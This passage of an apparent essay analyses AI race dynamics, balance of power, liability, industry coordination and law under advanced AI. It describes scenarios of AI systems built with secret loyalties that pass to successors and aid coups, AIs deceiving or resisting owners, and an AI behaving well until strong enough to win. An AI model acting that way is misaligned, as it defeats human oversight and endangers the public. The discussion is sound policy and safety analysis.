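So far, competition has gone more as Hanson expected. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 in the same week of February 2025. The models scored 140 and 137 on Anthropic's index of AI abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), although the test settings differed. Rivals have also copied advances quickly. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described how it had trained it.

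Progress has sped up without the sudden jump that Yudkowsky described. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its own index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

Yudkowsky was closer to right than Hanson about what makes AI capable. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and surpassed earlier programs within days. Yudkowsky argued that this supported his view even more strongly than he had expected, because a fairly simple general method had beaten centuries of human knowledge of the game. Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task. Language models give some support to both views, since one system can write code, translate and do mathematics, but it learned to do so from an enormous stock of knowledge that people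 had written down.

Their main disagreement remains open, because Yudkowsky expected the jump only once AI could do most of the work of improving AI. The chain reaction in Fermi's nuclear pile likewise became self-sustaining only after the pile crossed a threshold. Years of close competition before such a threshold are therefore only weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

### Buterin on why leads grow

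Vitalik Buterin's December 2025 essay *Balance of power* gave a more general reason to worry about runaway leads, one that applies to governments and companies even if no AI ever redesigns itself. A party with twice the resources of its rival can often make slightly more than twice the progress, because it can spread its fixed costs more widely or afford projects that the rival cannot. The next year it has slightly more than twice the resources, and the gap keeps growing. If nothing counteracts this, the strongest party eventually controls everything.

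Buterin thinks two forces used to stop one party from dominating. First, large organisations are inefficient. Their members spend time on meetings and internal politics, and big empires had to govern over long distances. Second, knowledge spreads. Workers change jobs and take their skills with them, poor countries trade with rich ones and learn from them, and competitors take products apart to see how they work.

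He argues that technology is weakening both forces. Automation lets a few people run an operation that once needed thousands, so organisations can grow with less difficulty coordinating people. Companies can also sell a product without giving up control of it. Someone who bought a power loom in 1850 could open it up, repair it and copy it, but a customer who pays to use an AI model over the internet sees only its answers, and the company can change the model at any time.

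A simple equation shows how much returns to scale matter. Let x be a party's power, and suppose that one party starts at 2 and another at 1. If each grows in proportion to its size, so that dx/dt = x, the leader always has exactly twice as much as the follower. Now suppose that growth depends on the square of a party's size:

dx/dt = x²

The solution is x = 1/(1/x₀ − t), where x₀ is the starting value. By t = 0.4 the leader has reached 10 and the follower only 1.7, so the leader is six times as powerful. By t = 0.45 it is eleven times as powerful. In the equation, the leader's power becomes infinite at t = 0.5, which can't happen in reality because materials, energy or ideas would run short first.

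The follower stays half a unit of time behind and will also reach 10, at t = 0.9. The difference in power can therefore grow even while the lag stays the same. If AI developers' abilities grew like this, being "six months behind" might at first mean having a slightly worse product and, a few years later, a hopeless military position.

Diffusion changes the result. Suppose the follower also copies from the leader at a rate k, which adds k times the difference between them to its growth:

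dy/dt = y² + k(x − y)

Here x is the leader's power and y is the follower's. The leader still reaches 10 at t = 0.4, but the follower does better.

| Rate of copying (k) | Follower at t = 0.4 | Leader's power compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 6 times |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.1 times |
| 5 | 7.8 | 1.3 times |

With a copying rate of 5, the follower nearly catches up. This supports Buterin's emphasis on diffusion, but the ratio between the two shrinks only while the copying rate, k, is greater than the follower's own growth rate, y. In the last row, y passes 5 at about t = 0.34, and the ratio then starts to grow again. When growth accelerates, a fixed copying rate is enough only for a while. Workers who change jobs every three years might keep rival companies roughly level when a generation of technology lasts ten years, but not when it lasts six months.

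### Making the leader share

Buterin wants governments to force technology to spread more widely. He cites the European Union's rule that phones use a common charging port, China's demands that foreign companies transfer technology, and American efforts to ban non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining rivals. He also likes "copyleft" software licences, which let anyone use a program as long as they share their own versions on the same terms. A stronger policy would tax products according to how proprietary they are and exempt companies that publish their technology.

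Buterin's other remedy is adversarial interoperability, a term he takes from the writer Cory Doctorow. It means building something that works with an existing product without its maker's permission. Cheap third-party ink cartridges for printers are an example. Buterin suggests alternative apps for social networks, which would let people stay in touch with their friends while avoiding the company's own feed and advertisements. Much of a platform's power comes from users losing touch with everyone on it if they leave. Alternative apps would weaken that power without a rival having to build a whole new network.

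These ideas are promising for ordinary companies, but politically difficult. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked the American government's nationwide ban on non-compete agreements before it took effect. A heavy tax on secrets might also discourage companies from working on inventions that take years to become profitable. Patents address this by giving inventors a temporary monopoly in exchange for publication, but the monopoly lasts twenty years, which is a long time in a field where a one-year lead might matter.

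The technologies that are most important to share may also be the most dangerous. Forcing an AI developer to publish a model that helps people make plagues would reduce the developer's advantage, but it would also enable more people to cause mass harm. Buterin hopes that d/acc's defensive technologies will make sharing safer. Until they do, a government could require developers to share with a few competent rivals or public bodies. This would help preserve a balance of power without giving everyone access, but it would leave power with a small group whose members might collude.

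Mandatory diffusion also can't easily restrain the authority that enforces it. A government able to make the largest AI company reveal its methods might keep the best ones for itself. Rival states would then have to check that government's power, and no court can order a state to share its military AI with its rivals.

### How far ahead the leading developers are

The strongest AI models are now held, unreleased, by the companies that made them. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Two weeks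 earlier, OpenAI had shown results for its own unreleased November model.

Comparisons of public products therefore understate how far the two leading companies are ahead of everyone else, including the makers of open-weight models, whose models trail the best public ones by months. These comparisons don't show that one leader is far ahead of the other. Both have unreleased models, and their main published figures are hard to compare because the companies used different data.

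Money and chips explain less of the lead than many people assumed. Kaplan reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, including some that set new records, and he credited rapid progress in algorithms. A rival that learns these algorithms can catch up without an enormous data centre, but one that doesn't is at a disadvantage. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

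Small training runs are also easier to hide. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter worried that such runs would undermine treaties that rely on monitoring large computers. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that he guessed training a model as capable as the first version of Fable would still take about 10²⁶ calculations, even with the newest methods.

AI has begun to do AI research, which is the condition for Yudkowsky's jump. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. It proposes measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how developers allocate computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures and plans to let independent evaluators monitor them from inside the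 company.

How much this has sped up progress is uncertain. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He uses a model in which progress depends on both research labour, whether human or AI, and the computing power available for experiments:

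progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

On this formula, ten times as much labour makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast if computing power stays the same, because researchers have to wait their turn to test ideas. If computing power also rises tenfold, progress is ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy its researchers more computing power once AI had made them more productive. If he is right, a company with brilliant AI researchers can't easily get far ahead of a rival with more chips.

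Whether AI-led research would run away even without more chips depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains the usual test, which uses a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement in AI more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next one, and slows if r is below 1. If research inputs double in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, r is about 1.6. If the same gain took four times the inputs, r would be about 0.8. In a simple version of the model, accumulated research grows just like the x² example when r is 2.

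Past data may exaggerate r. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of their apparent benefit came from the computing power that companies kept adding. Davidson guesses that the error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. He wants them to publish the figures that would settle whether he is right.

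The latest results do not clearly show runaway AI progress. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that one measure of OpenAI's progress, how well its models predict text before further training, has improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The models' measured abilities have not accelerated nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. The tests may be part of the difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

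### Whether rivals can see it coming

A balance of power depends on such measurements, because rivals need to know how far ahead the leader is to decide when to act. The prediction measure that Anthropic and OpenAI published can mislead them. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical results on it but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Anthropic had improved them through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. A rival that relied only on the published measure would have missed this progress.

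Outside inspectors can see more. In the spring of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

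Relying on rivals to stop one party from dominating is difficult because the details that would let them judge Anthropic's lead might also help them reduce it. Publishing those details would support a balance of power but speed up the race. A trusted inspector can warn the public without revealing them, but a warning without evidence is easier to ignore, and a foreign government has little reason to trust an American inspector.

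### A seizure of power from inside

Even a perfect balance between countries or companies would not stop someone from taking over one of them. Amadori and colleagues note that a state might win an AI race and still fail to stay stable internally. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar concluded that advanced AI could let a very small group, possibly one person, seize power in a country, including an established democracy.

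Coups normally need many helpers. Soldiers have to take over buildings, officials have to keep the government running, and a plot can collapse if enough of them refuse or talk. If AI systems can do this work, the plotters need fewer people. The study describes three ways in which this could happen:

- A head of state or company leader openly makes AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law. A president might do this while replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI.
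- Someone secretly builds loyalty into a system that others trust. An AI that designs its successors might pass the loyalty on, so that it later turns up in military equipment.
- A few people get exclusive access to very capable AI, which they use to plan strategy, hack computers, influence the public or develop weapons.

The unreleased models of 2026 show that exclusive access to leading AI is already normal, at least for a few months at a time, but not that those models could help anyone overthrow a government. The study's scenarios require AI that is much better than experts at politics or war, or armed forces that have handed a great deal of control to machines. The plotters would also have to trust the AI to follow orders it had never carried out before.

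Still, the argument is right that the usual checks have a weakness. Madison expected ambitious people in one branch of government to resist ambitious people in another, which assumes that different people run the branches. If the army, the tax office and the courts all used AI from one company, a hidden loyalty in that AI could affect all three at once, leaving no rival institution to notice. Buying from several developers would help if they had not copied the flaw from each other. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders test for secret loyalties and share powerful capabilities among several parties. Internal access rules matter too, because safeguards do little to constrain a chief executive who can switch them off without anyone else's approval.

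### Verdon's case for speed

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, doubts that anyone should try to steer AI. He debated the question with Buterin in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (April 2026), a podcast from the investment firm a16z. Both men fear concentrated power and value open source software, but they disagree about whether people can safely choose which technologies to speed up and which to slow down.

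Verdon has argued against such choices since 2022, when he helped start the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement. His argument, which is close to Hayek's, is that an economy adapts to new technology better than any planner can, because many people try different things and the successful ones spread. He adds that safety rules tend to favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and governments, which can exempt themselves. He thinks ordinary people will be safest if they have powerful AI of their own, so that no great gap separates them from large institutions. That requires cheap computing, which Extropic is trying to provide with chips that use random electrical noise for some AI calculations.

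His suspicion of planners is well founded, and it applies to Buterin's own emergency plan, in which international bodies could shut down most industrial AI hardware. Whoever captured those bodies would have enormous leverage. Personal AI could help people resist manipulation and find weaknesses in a government's case against them.

Faster growth does not by itself preserve a balance, though. If everyone in the x² example grew ten times as fast, the leader would gain the same sixfold advantage in a tenth of the time. Followers would do even worse if copying did not speed up too, and much copying depends on people changing jobs, courts deciding cases and factories retooling. Cheap chips don't automatically close the gap either, because the richest party can buy the most of them.

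Verdon's case therefore depends on knowledge and capable models spreading quickly without anyone forcing companies to share them. So far they have spread within months, fast enough to keep several developers competitive. But Anthropic is already removing evidence from a safety report to stop rivals from catching up, and it would have more reason to do so if its lead began to grow by itself.

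## Whether competition leaves room for caution

A balance of power needs several rivals that stay close in capability, as the leading AI developers have so far. But a company whose rival is two months behind will hesitate to spend three months on safety tests, and the rival will hesitate for the same reason. Both may skip the tests even if each wants everyone to run them.

Sometimes the cause is a race that puts careful competitors at a disadvantage. Bostrom imagines that the physicists preparing the first atomic test had found a 1 per cent chance that the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. They would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not.

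In other cases, people do something whose harm falls mostly on others. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander uses the example of a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm could earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. An owner who then switches the filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. Whatever the others do, switching off saves the owner $300 and costs them $1, so sooner or later everyone is earning nothing again.

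Races and pollution (Bostrom's Types 2a and 2b) need different remedies. A company without rivals has no reason to race, but it may still pollute someone else's lake. A fine can stop a polluter, but it adds little in a race towards a disaster that would kill the racers, because they already have a stronger reason to avoid it. AI developers may face both problems, because one that neglects safety endangers itself and eight billion people who have no share in the profits.

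### A race with numbers

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

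A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.7. The weaker team can beat that with a safety level slightly below 0.5, which gives it almost an even chance of success. Letting the stronger team win is worth only 0.4 to the weaker team (a 0.8 chance of a safe outcome that it values at 0.5), so it will cut its safety and win. To prevent this, the stronger team has to lower its own safety level to 0.6. The weaker team would then need a level below 0.3 to win, and since it can expect 0.3 by losing, it has nothing to gain. The stronger team wins with a 40 per cent chance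 of disaster, although both teams would have preferred it to win safely.

When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the same lead of 0.3 would give a safety level of only 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
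|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The top row is the easiest place to see why more teams are more dangerous. A team that gives up a little safety gains a little extra chance of winning, and in this model that gain is the same however many rivals it has. Its own AI also becomes more likely to fail, but this matters only if the team wins. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the risk of failure is just enough to keep it careful. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so the risk deters it less, and safety falls to 0.4.

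Information adds danger because it lets teams work out when recklessness would help them win. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by cutting corners. A leader that knows its rival is close has to cut corners to stay in front. When no team knows where it or its rivals stand, every team acts on the same average chance of winning.

Adding teams can lower the risk. When µ is 10, talent matters far more than corner-cutting. If each team then knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Halving it to 0.5 cuts the risk in the bottom row of the table to 23 per cent for two teams and 45 per cent for five.

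The model simplifies a great deal by assuming a single race with one winner and no second place. Real AI companies have released dozens of systems, and coming second in one month has not ruined them. Some safety work also makes a product better, since customers don't want an AI that deletes their files. If most precautions were like that, a company could be careful and still win. The model fits best if one system will decide everything, as Yudkowsky expects, and if its makers think so too.

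It also makes some of the remedies from the previous section look risky. More rivals and better measurements of the leader help others resist it, but in the race model they usually make everybody less careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share technology or merge, but each merger removes a rival that might have kept the winner in check.

### Moloch and the musicians

Alexander generalised the problem in the essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He describes people competing for one thing until someone finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who make the trade prosper, so the others have to copy them or drop out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up. In his example, rats on an island compose great works of art until food runs short. Rats that spend the time foraging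 instead have more surviving young, so after some generations no rat makes art.

Alexander gives four reasons why life is not already like that. Resources are sometimes plentiful, which lets people be inefficient. Bodies have limits, so even a slave owner has to let slaves sleep. Markets and elections often reward giving people what they want. And people can coordinate through laws, unions, customs or disapproval of cheats. He expects technology to weaken the first three. A coffee grower has to please customers, for example, but could profit at their expense by using a new pesticide that makes them ill in a way they can't trace.

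The remaining option is coordination, but Alexander doubts that partial coordination can work. A society that walls itself off to protect art and leisure still has to compete with everyone outside. He ends by hoping for a superintelligent "gardener" that shares human values and can overrule competition everywhere. He recognises the risk, and describes politics as a trade-off between failing to coordinate and risking a dictator like Stalin.

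Bostrom had made a similar argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), about people who have moved their minds into computers, where they can copy and edit them. In one scenario, they replace parts of their minds with standard modules that work better, until nothing conscious is left. In the other, minds that give up humour, music and play outcompete those that keep them. Such pleasures may have evolved partly to show off one's fitness, and software could prove its quality more efficiently. A group might tax its most ruthless members to protect the rest, but using resources this way would weaken it against groups without such a tax. Bostrom concluded that, under these conditions, only a singleton could prevent the loss, by changing which traits evolution favours everywhere at once.

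How fast this happens depends on how fast the competitors grow. Suppose two groups start at the same size, but one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other spends some of its effort on music and grows by 1.8 per cent. After 1,000 years the musicians are about 12 per cent of the total, and after 3,000 years about 0.3 per cent. If the faster group doubled every week instead, and music slowed its rival by the same proportion, the musicians would fall to 12 per cent in about seven months.

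But in this example there are far more musicians at the end than at the beginning, even though their share of the population falls. They disappear only if resources run out and the faster group can take what the musicians have. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on scarcity and weak property rights as well as competition. It also depends on the assumption that people who care about music won't postpone it. A patient musician could work as hard as anyone for a century, keep an equal share of the wealth, and play music afterwards.

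The blog Nintil replied that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume that people are entirely selfish, and that cooperation can win if they are only 95 per cent selfish. This is persuasive for the lake, where fish farmers who know each other will often accept a small loss to shame or boycott someone who has switched off a filter, and a few who enjoy doing so may be enough. The argument is weaker for a race. Cutting enmity from 1 to 0.95 in the five-team race lowers the risk by only one or two percentage points, because each team still gains a lot by winning.

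People have also coordinated without a singleton. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and threatened to stop trading them with countries that didn't join. But few companies made the chemicals, substitutes soon became affordable, and cheating for a year would not have given a country control of the world.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

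Libertarians propose to fix the polluted lake by making people pay for the damage they do. If each farm had to compensate the other 999, its waste would cost it $999 a month, so it would buy the filter. Nobody would need to plan how the lake is used or even know which filter was best. This is the common-law approach that More admired, and for ordinary accidents it is often better than a rulebook.

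Liability gives a company too little reason for caution when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing Bostrom's threshold disaster, the death of 1.2 billion people. At $1 million per life, which is low by the standards of rich countries, the damage would be $1,200 trillion. A precaution that halves the risk is then worth $6 trillion to the world. But the company can lose at most its $1 trillion, so the precaution is worth only $5 billion to its owners. If it costs $10 billion, a company that cares only about money won't take it.

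Robin Hanson, who doubted that one AI project would run away from the rest, proposed a partial solution in *Foom Liability* (2023). He would make companies pay extra for smaller accidents that resemble the start of a catastrophe. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

Here H is the harm done, M is a minimum amount and F is a number above 1. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident, such as an AI that deceived people, improved itself or resisted its owners. If F is 2 and M is small, an accident that did $10 million of harm and involved five of the signs would cost the company about $320 million. The company pays while it still has money and a court still exists.

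Heavy penalties for small accidents are a clever way to make companies pay now for the risk of a later disaster, and the idea deserves more attention from people who want detailed rules. But it depends on small accidents coming first and on outsiders finding out about them. A company facing a 32-fold penalty would have a strong reason to hide evidence that its AI had deceived anyone. The penalties also can't work if an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win, because there would be no earlier accident to punish.

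Insurance could make a company pay for its risks up front, even if no accident ever happens. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the company, and to charge more if it finds careless work. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, long before most governments did. But an insurer can go bankrupt as well. The world's reinsurers, which insure the insurers, together had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024, less than the $1 trillion the company started with.

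Nuclear power ran into this limit early. In 1957 American insurers were willing to cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the combined total, because companies would not build reactors otherwise. So taxpayers and potential victims carried the largest risks, and operators had less reason to worry about them. A government could instead ban projects that nobody will insure. That might be sensible, but libertarians hoped to avoid such bans.

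### Reputation and private standards

Nuclear operators created one of the best examples of private governance. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades American plants. Chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The operators had good reason to police one another, because a second accident anywhere might have closed every plant in the country.

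AI companies also share a reputation, and a disaster at one could bring harsh laws for all. But private standards worked in an industry with little competition. Most American electricity companies had local monopolies at the time, so a company that shut down a plant for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. A federal regulator could also close a plant that ignored the institute, and the accident that frightened the operators had killed nobody.

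Outsiders have been grading AI companies for some time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) failed three companies, xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, possibly in response to poor grades, though it may have had other reasons to improve. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually given up their bans on military work since 2024. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalised open models, whose users can add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It also saw a risk in a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else.

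Mistral has an interest in saying so, but its reply points to a real weakness of reputation. People can reward good conduct only if they agree on what it is and have a reason to reward it. Customers face the same problem as the fish farmers with their filters, because a customer who picks a safer but weaker model bears the whole disadvantage of the weaker model but shares the safety benefit with everyone on Earth.

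Employees may be a better check, because they know more and are hard to replace. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported his view that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. One resignation proves little about either company. A company that kept losing researchers for this reason would have to pay attention, although the researchers who stayed would tend to be those least bothered by its priorities.

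### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic tried for more than two years to show that one company could be careful and lead others to do the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in September 2023 the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards.

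Anthropic's safety policy partly succeeded. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. The policy also led Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require published safety frameworks. However, Anthropic could afford these safeguards and introduce them without falling behind.

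On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the commitment. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

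Here a company in the race describes what the race model predicts. The case is an imperfect test of the model, because Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it gave up the promise before keeping it had required much sacrifice. It also had reasons unrelated to rivals. A rule to pause at a threshold is hard to keep when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's models could pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. By the time a long laboratory trial was over, more powerful models were available.

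Anthropic now makes two promises to delay that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match their level of protection, and delay if it has to.

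In the race model, too, a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. By late 2026 the conditions for the promise that applies to a clear leader looked hard to meet, since OpenAI also had a powerful unreleased model. The promise to match careful competitors could let all companies be careful without falling behind, if every company made it and could see that the others were keeping it. But if each waits for proof that the others are careful, they may all remain careless. Information adds to the danger in the race model, but here it would reduce it, provided that companies could see one another's precautions as well as one another's progress. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

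A voluntary policy is also easy to change. Anthropic's list of versions shows three further revisions by 26 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Anthropic yields to this pressure and also adds to it, because every model it releases gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

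### Subscribers sue over a slowdown

If one company cannot slow down alone, several might agree to do it together. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking for government support for a global effort. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

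Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) summarises their argument that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which leaves subscribers with less for their money. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They want to stop a private deal that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

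The suit may fail because American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and praising a rival's essay in public may not be enough. If there was such an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that a group cannot justify suppressing competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and a safety defence of an agreement to slow AI down would rely on much the same argument.

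There are good reasons for such a strict rule. In 1969 the American government accused the big carmakers of agreeing to hold back smog-reducing equipment. The carmakers had described their cooperation as joint research, and they settled without admitting guilt. Companies that promise to slow down together might also slow down their safety work, or use the meetings to fix prices and keep out newcomers. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that leaving AI safety to deals between profit-seeking companies could get everyone killed.

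Still, the rule might expose companies to damages if they agreed to be careful together. A company may lawfully be careful alone, but Anthropic has explained why it won't promise to be. Governments may require every company to be careful, but they have moved slowly, and an agreement among the companies could come sooner. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to let the companies discuss safety, while Altman thought that safety work need not wait for one. Guidance from regulators might be enough for companies to share test results, but they would probably want something firmer before agreeing to delay products worth billions.

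Many libertarians would solve this by abolishing antitrust law. They argue that it is unnecessary because cartels collapse on their own, since each member can profit by secretly undercutting the others and outsiders can undercut them all. If that is right, an agreement to slow down would collapse in the same way. A member that secretly kept training its model would gain an advantage over the rest, and companies that had never signed would gain on all of them. An antitrust waiver would not provide the inspections of companies' computers or the penalties for cheating that the agreement would need to last.

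## Whether law and human bargaining power survive capable AI

Some libertarians and transhumanists hope that AIs will come to need the law as companies do, and that people could then live safely beside machines much more capable than themselves. Even a company that opposes antitrust law relies on the courts to enforce its contracts.

### Hanson's retirement country

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. People would look for work, cheap goods and safety from thieves. Few would look for a place where everyone was short, stupid and sickly, or compare countries by how people answer surveys about values. Hanson thought people should choose their future robots in the same way. He wanted capable robots that obeyed the law, whereas his students wanted robots that were weak and easy to kill, and two dozen experts at a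 workshop wanted robots with the right values. He argued that people need not care much what robots want if robots can get it only through trade.

While robots are about as capable as people, they would make good business partners. Once they are vastly more capable, people would be like pensioners who have retired abroad. They would have few skills to sell and would live on their savings, so they would mainly need the robots to respect their property. Hanson's hope depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as they use with people, because a robot that took a person's savings would then weaken a rule that also protects its own.

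*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a blog post about Hanson's claim, explains how law could protect humans even from AIs that don't care about them. In a lawless group, the strongest coalition takes what it likes, but under law nearly everyone commits in advance to side with the victim, so a robber faces a majority. Anyone who wants to overturn this has to build a coalition with more than half of all the power before somebody reports the plot. Recruits also have to worry that they will be the next victims once robbing minorities becomes normal.

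Suppose each recruit to a plot has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If three AIs hold most of the power, a plotter needs two recruits, and the chance of a report is about 10 per cent. If power is spread so widely that the plotter needs 50 recruits, the chance is 92 per cent. So the law could protect people who have no power, as long as many independent parties have some. But copies of one AI are not independent. If all 50 recruits are copies that would make the same choice, the chance of a report stays near 5 per cent.

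An obvious line between the strong and the weak is also dangerous, because a majority can rob a minority more safely if everyone knows where the robbery will stop. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The US government drove the Cherokee out in 1838 anyway, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died. White settlers had little reason to fear for their own farms, because everyone knew whose land the government was taking. The difference between people and machines may be just as obvious. The blog post therefore favours a wide range of robots and human-robot hybrids, all under the same laws.

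Developers might instead train AIs to respect the law whether or not the AIs need its protection. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) argues for a "law-first approach" to alignment. But a developer who can reliably teach an AI to obey the law can probably teach it other values too, and would then need Hanson's argument less.

### AIs that inform on one another

David Brin, a science fiction writer who trained as a physicist, wants AIs to do much of the policing of other AIs. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he argued that societies have only ever restrained powerful people by setting them against each other, lawyer against lawyer and company against company. He expects that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, and he would reward those that do with extra memory, processing power or physical resources.

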